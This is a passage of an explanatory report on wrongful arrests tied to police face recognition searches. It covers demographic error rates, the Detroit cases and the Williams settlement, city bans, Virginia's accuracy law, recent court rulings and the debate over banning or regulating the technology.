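The ACLU argues that demographic differences in error rates contributed. In its complaint for Williams, it cites the NIST finding that some groups had up to 100 times as many false positives as others. It also says that both algorithms Rank One submitted to the study misidentified Black people at far higher rates than white people. The Rank One results are the most direct link between the study and any of the four arrests, because a Rank One algorithm put Williams on the candidate list.

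But Grother and colleagues thought such differences did not matter in searches without a threshold, and Michigan's search had no effective threshold. The system would also have returned 243 candidates per algorithm for a white thief. The hundredfold figure is also a poor guide to the three men's cases, because one of the more accurate algorithms in NIST's mugshot test showed a far smaller gap for Black men than for Black women.

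The measured differences could therefore have mattered most in Woodruff's case. The search that led to her arrest returned 73 candidates, which may mean that Detroit's system applied some cut-off. If so, a high false match rate for Black women could have lengthened the list. Even without a cut-off, searches for people in a group with many false matches may return wrong candidates who look more convincing to a reviewer. Nobody has shown that either effect occurred in these cases.

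Poor probe images can ruin a search for anyone, and they explain the three Detroit searches better than the Parks case, in which the probe was a licence portrait. They may also widen racial differences, but this is less certain. The ACLU complaint cites a 2021 study by Cavazos and colleagues in which demographic differences grew as the comparisons became harder, but that study compared East Asian and white faces. The 2023 study of blur and resolution in one-to-many searches did compare African Americans with white people, and it found that degraded probes produced a much larger gap between men and women than between the two races.

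However good the algorithm is, a search for a Black offender tends to return Black candidates, so if police arrest an innocent person, that person will usually be Black too. King cites a 2022 study by Johnson and colleagues that associated police use of face recognition with higher arrest rates for Black people and lower rates for white people. This association cannot separate the effect of the software from police decisions about whom to search for and arrest.

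The choice of photo database also affects who is at risk of a false match. Woodruff was matched to an arrest photograph, which police had only because they had arrested her before, and Black Americans are overrepresented in databases of such photographs. Williams was matched to a driver's licence photograph, which did not require any previous contact with the police.

Human reviewers also made errors. The ACLU brief cites research by David White in which people choosing matches from candidate lists were wrong about half the time. It also cites evidence that people are worse at recognising faces of other races and tend to trust a computer's suggestion too readily. Johnston is white, and she knew about the computer's suggestion before she saw the lineup.

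The clearest cause common to all four arrests is that police sought them without reliable evidence independent of the suspect's appearance. Detroit's police chief at the time, James Craig, called Bussa's work on the Williams case "clearly sloppy, sloppy investigative work". Craig also estimated that the software, used alone, would misidentify people 96% of the time. His figure was not a measured error rate, but it reflects how many wrong candidates such searches return.

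Detectives' carelessness explains only part of what happened, because their departments gave them a tool that makes it easy to treat a false match as an identification. The ACLU of Maryland found that in most known cases, police had been warned that a match was only a lead and arrested the innocent person anyway. The evidence for blaming how police used the searches is stronger than the evidence for blaming a racial difference in the algorithms. Even if error rates had been equal across races, police would still have failed to make the missing checks of alibis, fingerprints or eyewitnesses.

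### The known cases and the missing total

When Woodruff sued in August 2023, the ACLU counted six people who had reported being falsely accused after police used face recognition searches. All six were Black, and Woodruff was the first woman. Another of the six, Randal Reid, spent nearly a week in jail in Georgia on a Louisiana warrant. A Louisiana sheriff's office later agreed to pay him $200,000, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest in US linked to facial recognition error*.

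By December 2024 the ACLU said the plaintiffs in "nearly every" known American lawsuit of this kind were Black, having earlier said all of them were. Dillon's arrest and that of Angela Lipps, a Tennessee woman who spent months in jail over bank fraud in North Dakota, raise the count from six to at least eight by the end of 2026.

These cases cannot show how much more often such arrests happen to Black people, because nobody knows how many searches police run for offenders of each race or how many wrongful arrests never become public. The ACLU brief cites a *Washington Post* investigation that obtained records of more than 1,000 criminal cases in which police used face recognition, from departments in 15 states. Police had routinely failed to tell defendants about the searches. A defendant who is not told may spend time in jail, or even plead guilty, without learning that the case began with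 a face search.

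## City bans, police rules and court rulings

Between May and October 2019, San Francisco, Somerville, Oakland and Berkeley banned their own departments from using face recognition. Neither the NIST study nor the wrongful arrests can have caused these bans. NIST published its study that December, and although police had already arrested Parks and Oliver, the public first heard of such a case on June 24, 2020, when *The New York Times* reported the arrest of Robert Williams.

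### What councils and companies cited

San Francisco's supervisors made a civil rights argument and gave no error rates. In the findings of their ordinance, which amended the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Administrative Code* (2019), they wrote that face recognition would "exacerbate racial injustice" and threaten people's freedom from constant government monitoring. An error by a licence-plate reader helped lead to the ordinance. According to the Los Angeles Times' *San Francisco bans city use of facial recognition technology tools* (2019), the city began rethinking its policy after a reader mistook Denise Green's Lexus for a stolen car in 2014 and six officers forced her to her knees at gunpoint.

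Three companies stopped or limited their sales of face recognition during the protests over the killing of George Floyd by a Minneapolis police officer in May 2020. IBM told Congress on June 8 that it no longer offered general-purpose face recognition software. Two days later Amazon barred police from using its Rekognition software for a year, a pause it later extended indefinitely. On June 11 Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police until Congress regulated it. All three acted before Williams's arrest was reported. Their restrictions would not have prevented the arrest, because Michigan used algorithms from Rank One and NEC.

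Boston's council received the proposed ban in early May and passed it on the day the Williams story was published. In the ordinance attached to the Boston City Council's *Report of Committee Chair* (2020), councillors cited the use of face surveillance during the pandemic, lower accuracy for African American and Asian American faces, and bans in four other Massachusetts cities and towns. They did not mention NIST or any arrest. The reference to Asian Americans suggests that they knew of NIST's results, at least indirectly, because *Gender Shades* compared lighter and darker skin and did not test Asian faces as a group.

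In covering the vote, Cities Today mentioned the NIST study, and Alabama Public Radio (2020) reported an error rate of up to 35% for darker-skinned women, a figure from the MIT research on gender classifiers. Inaccuracy was not the only objection. Crockford and Falcon-Morano (2020), writing for the ACLU of Massachusetts in *Proposed Ordinance Banning Face Surveillance in the City of Boston*, called face surveillance "dystopian, biased, anti-democratic". Boston's police told the council that they did not use the technology because it was unreliable.

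The link to NIST is stronger in Portland, Oregon, although the city began drafting its ordinance before the study appeared. The city's *First Public draft of the public use of Facial Recognition Ordinance* (2019) is dated November 8, six weeks before the study. When the council passed two bans in September 2020, one for city bureaus and one for private businesses, it cited racial and gender bias and the lack of any certification process that a city could rely on. The city's *34.10.010 Purpose*, the opening clause of the private ban, refers to error rates by race and gender found in "vendor testing", and NIST's programme was then called the Face Recognition Vendor Test. The city's *Impact Statement* adds bias against older people, which NIST had also measured. The study therefore probably supplied evidence for a ban that Portland was already writing. The council did not cite the arrests in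 its findings, although the Williams case was public by then.

### How the restrictions work

Boston's ordinance bans the city from using face recognition software or information from a face search, so Boston police may not ask another agency to run a search for them. That matters because Detroit police did not run the Williams search themselves. Boston police may still use evidence about a specific crime if another agency produced it without a request from the city. Anyone can sue over a violation, and a court must award legal fees to a plaintiff who wins. The ordinance also bars the results from the city's own proceedings, but it does not bind state criminal courts.

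San Francisco's ban has a similar exception for information that a department receives without asking, if the department logs it. However, *The Washington Post* reported in 2024 that San Francisco police had asked outside agencies for at least five searches since 2019.

Portland's second ordinance, *Prohibit the use of Face Recognition Technologies by private entities*, took effect in January 2021 and bans private businesses from using the technology in places open to the public, such as shops and hotels. According to Perkins Coie's *Time to Face the Country's Strictest Facial Recognition Law* (2020), a business that breaks it can owe damages of up to $1,000 a day. City staff described the ban as a precaution, since few such places in Portland used the technology. The ban addresses harms like those at Rite Aid more directly than police errors, but private use of the technology and police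 errors can overlap. Burt (2026), in *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training*, describes a wrongful arrest suit in Nevada that raises questions about police reliance on private security systems.

Detroit restricts face recognition searches to serious crimes. Police must reasonably suspect that the result will help an active investigation of robbery, sexual assault, aggravated assault, homicide or first-degree home invasion. This rule reduces the number of searches but does not make them more reliable. It would have blocked the search for the watch thief, but not the one that led to Woodruff, because that crime was a robbery and carjacking.

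Other places require a judge's approval. Massachusetts has required a court order for most police face recognition searches since 2021. Before the search, a judge can ask whether the person in the probe image is connected to a crime. In the Williams case, the person plainly was, since the video showed a theft. Police made their mistake later, when they identified Williams as the thief.

### Virginia's accuracy test

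In 2021 Virginia's legislature barred local and campus police from using face recognition unless a later statute expressly allowed it. It passed such a statute the next year, and since July 2022 police have been able to use an algorithm that NIST has evaluated if it has a true positive rate of at least 98% on a relevant dataset and "minimal performance variations" between demographic groups.

In a search, the true positive rate counts only people who are in the gallery, so a score of 98% means a false negative rate of 2%. Suppose police run 100 searches and half the offenders are in the gallery. An algorithm that passes with a score of 98% finds 49 of those 50 and misses one. It can't find the other 50 offenders because they aren't in the gallery. If the search has no threshold, police still receive candidate lists for the 51 searches that didn't find the offender, and everyone on those lists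 is innocent.

If officials apply the requirement of small demographic variations to false positives, it could exclude an algorithm whose false positive rate differs widely between groups. But the study did not test surveillance images or human reviewers, so meeting the requirement gives little assurance that the algorithm can correctly identify a thief who is wearing a cap and whose face is only 43 pixels wide in the image. It also does not show whether detectives will check an alibi.

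Another part of the 2022 law, more relevant to the failures in the arrests, bars police from using a match in an affidavit to establish probable cause for a search or arrest warrant. Defendants can still use a match as evidence of innocence, but police must give the magistrate other evidence to get a warrant. If they offer a lineup pick and leave out the match, the magistrate may not learn that they found the suspect through face recognition.

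### The Williams settlement

Detroit already had a policy when its officers arrested Woodruff in 2023. Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024) quotes a police department statement saying that it had introduced three independent sign-offs after the Williams case. More reviewers can catch a careless comparison, but they all judge the same resemblance. Newsday reported that in August 2023, after Woodruff sued, the police chief announced that officers would need other evidence that a suspect had the "means, ability and opportunity" to commit the crime.

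The settlement with Williams made stricter rules enforceable. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024) includes the full agreement and the police directives attached to it. Most of the rules correspond to a particular failure:

| Rule | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|
| Only a witness who saw the offender in person may view a lineup. | Johnston, who picked Williams, had seen only the video. |
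| Before a photo lineup, a supervisor must confirm that independent, reliable evidence points to the suspect. | Detectives treated a search result as reason enough for a lineup. |
| The lineup may not contain the photograph that the search returned. | The witness against Woodruff picked the same arrest photograph that the search had returned. |
| An officer who does not know which person is the suspect shows the photographs one at a time. | Bussa knew, and stood a few feet from Johnston while she compared six photographs. |
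| Police may not tell the witness about the face search. | Johnston knew that it had produced a match. |
| A match and a lineup pick together cannot justify an arrest or a warrant request. | Police relied on this combination against Williams, Oliver and Woodruff. |
| The examiner must report defects in the probe, and the number and dates of the person's other photographs in the database. | The search returned Williams's expired licence photograph but not his current one. |
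| Investigators must attach the examiner's report to any warrant request. | Bussa's request called the result "a hit". |

The ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement (Williams v. City of Detroit)* (2024) calls a lineup built on a face match "rigged", and the ACLU of Michigan's *Facial Recognition* page blames such lineups for every known wrongful arrest in Detroit involving face recognition. Using a different photograph of the suspect does not solve this problem, because a lookalike also resembles the offender in his other pictures. Requiring independent evidence before the lineup helps more. In the earlier hypothetical, police put 100 leads into lineups, 10 of them right, and only 14% of the people witnesses picked were guilty. If checks of phone records and alibis first remove 81 of the 90 innocent people and one of the 10 guilty, witnesses view nine guilty and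 nine innocent suspects. If they pick 60% of the guilty and 40% of the innocent, as before, 60% of the people they pick are guilty.

That result depends on how good the checks are, and the directive does not define "reliable". Its examples of other evidence include eyewitness testimony, DNA and phone data, so lawyers could argue over whether a second witness who picks the same lookalike counts as independent evidence.

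The agreement also requires annual training on both directives for all officers. Detectives in the precinct units that use face recognition must learn how a search works, why a lead is not an identification, and that studies have found lower accuracy for people with darker skin. This last requirement is the only one in the agreement that addresses racial differences in accuracy, and the others would be just as useful if every algorithm were equally accurate for all groups.

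Detroit agreed to audit within 180 days every arrest and arrest warrant that followed a face recognition lead between February 2017 and August 10, 2023. If auditors find no independent evidence, the department must notify the prosecutor, but it is not required to notify the person arrested. In new cases, police must give prosecutors the search reports whenever charges are filed, which may allow defence lawyers to obtain them.

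The agreement binds only Detroit. The federal court can enforce it for four years, until June 2028, and during that time the city may not weaken the protections it added after Williams sued.

### Court rulings on face matches

On November 6, 2026, S. Chad Meredith, a federal judge in Kentucky, allowed Alain Vizcay Osorio to continue his suit against Ryan Kilmer, a detective in the city of Florence. Police had arrested Osorio in 2024 for check fraud, and prosecutors dropped the case after he showed that he had not been at the bank. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), Meredith ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He saw "good reason" to believe that Kilmer would not have obtained a warrant if he had fully explained how he identified Osorio.

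Meredith also refused to give Kilmer qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless they violated clearly established law. At this stage of a case, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true. Kilmer denies wrongdoing and can still contest the facts, and he may be able to claim immunity again once both sides have gathered evidence. Other courts do not have to follow the ruling.

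The Kentucky ruling also leaves open what counts as corroboration. Osorio alleges that Kilmer relied on the match alone, whereas Detroit police had a lineup pick in each of their three cases, and an officer in New Jersey had compared Parks's photograph with the suspect's. The ACLU (2024) argued in Woodruff's suit that a lineup based solely on a face search is inherently suggestive, but Judge Levy dismissed her claim. A police department could therefore obey the Kentucky ruling and still arrest the wrong person on a face match and a lineup pick, as happened to Woodruff.

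Ohio judge Richard McMonagle had reached a similar view in a murder case in January 2025, when he compared an uncorroborated match from the company Clearview AI to an anonymous tip, which cannot establish probable cause on its own, according to Biometric Update's *Judge throws out Clearview facial recognition match in US murder case*. Cleveland police had used the match to obtain a warrant to search Qeyeon Tolbert's home, where they found evidence that led to the murder charge. They had not told the judge who issued the warrant that they had relied on face recognition. McMonagle excluded the evidence, and prosecutors appealed, the ACLU of Ohio reported.

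### Bans since 2020

Several governments have loosened their bans or let them expire. Virginia replaced its near-ban within a year. New Orleans banned police use in December 2020, then allowed searches in violent crime cases in July 2022. California let its moratorium on face recognition in police body cameras expire at the start of 2023.

San Francisco's ban was still in force in 2024, when the *Post* reported the outside searches. Boston, Somerville, Oakland and Berkeley had not repealed their bans by early 2025. In January 2026, the City of Portland's *Chapter 34.10 Prohibit the use of Face Recognition Technologies by Private Entities* still contained the city's ban on private use.

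Newer proposals mostly regulate what police do with a match. In 2026 a New Jersey committee advanced a bill to limit the use of matches in arrest warrants. Two Florida bills would have required independent evidence before a lineup, as Detroit does, but neither received a hearing, according to Right on Crime, a conservative group that campaigns on criminal justice.

### Bans or regulated use

The best evidence for a ban is that police have repeatedly broken their own rules. Florence's policy, according to Osorio's complaint, treated a match only as a lead. Orlando's policy did too, but police there arrested Beau Burgess over a hotel fraud after a search matched his decades-old mugshot. His timecard placed him at work 70 miles away. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* put the number of wrongful arrests linked to the technology at more than a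 dozen in June 2026. A ban prevents police from misusing a match, unless they get one from a neighbouring agency. Supporters of bans also object to surveillance itself, which better algorithms or lineups would not change.

Supporters of regulated use can cite evidence that police face recognition may reduce violence. In *Police facial recognition applications and violent crime control in U.S. cities*, Johnson and colleagues (2024) studied 268 cities from 1997 to 2020. They used a difference-in-differences design, comparing changes in cities that adopted the technology with changes over the same period in cities that had not. Adoption was associated with lower rates of felony violence and homicide, especially in cities that adopted early, and the researchers found no increase in racial disparities in arrests for violent offences. But cities choose when to adopt and may also introduce other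 policing measures at about the same time, so the design cannot fully isolate the effect of face searches.

Johnson also led the 2022 study that associated police use of face recognition with a racial disparity in arrests. The two results are compatible because the 2022 study was not limited to violent offences. Together they give some support to a serious-crime limit like Detroit's, since the evidence of benefit concerns violence, while the disparity was found in arrests more broadly. But neither study measured how many of the people arrested were innocent.
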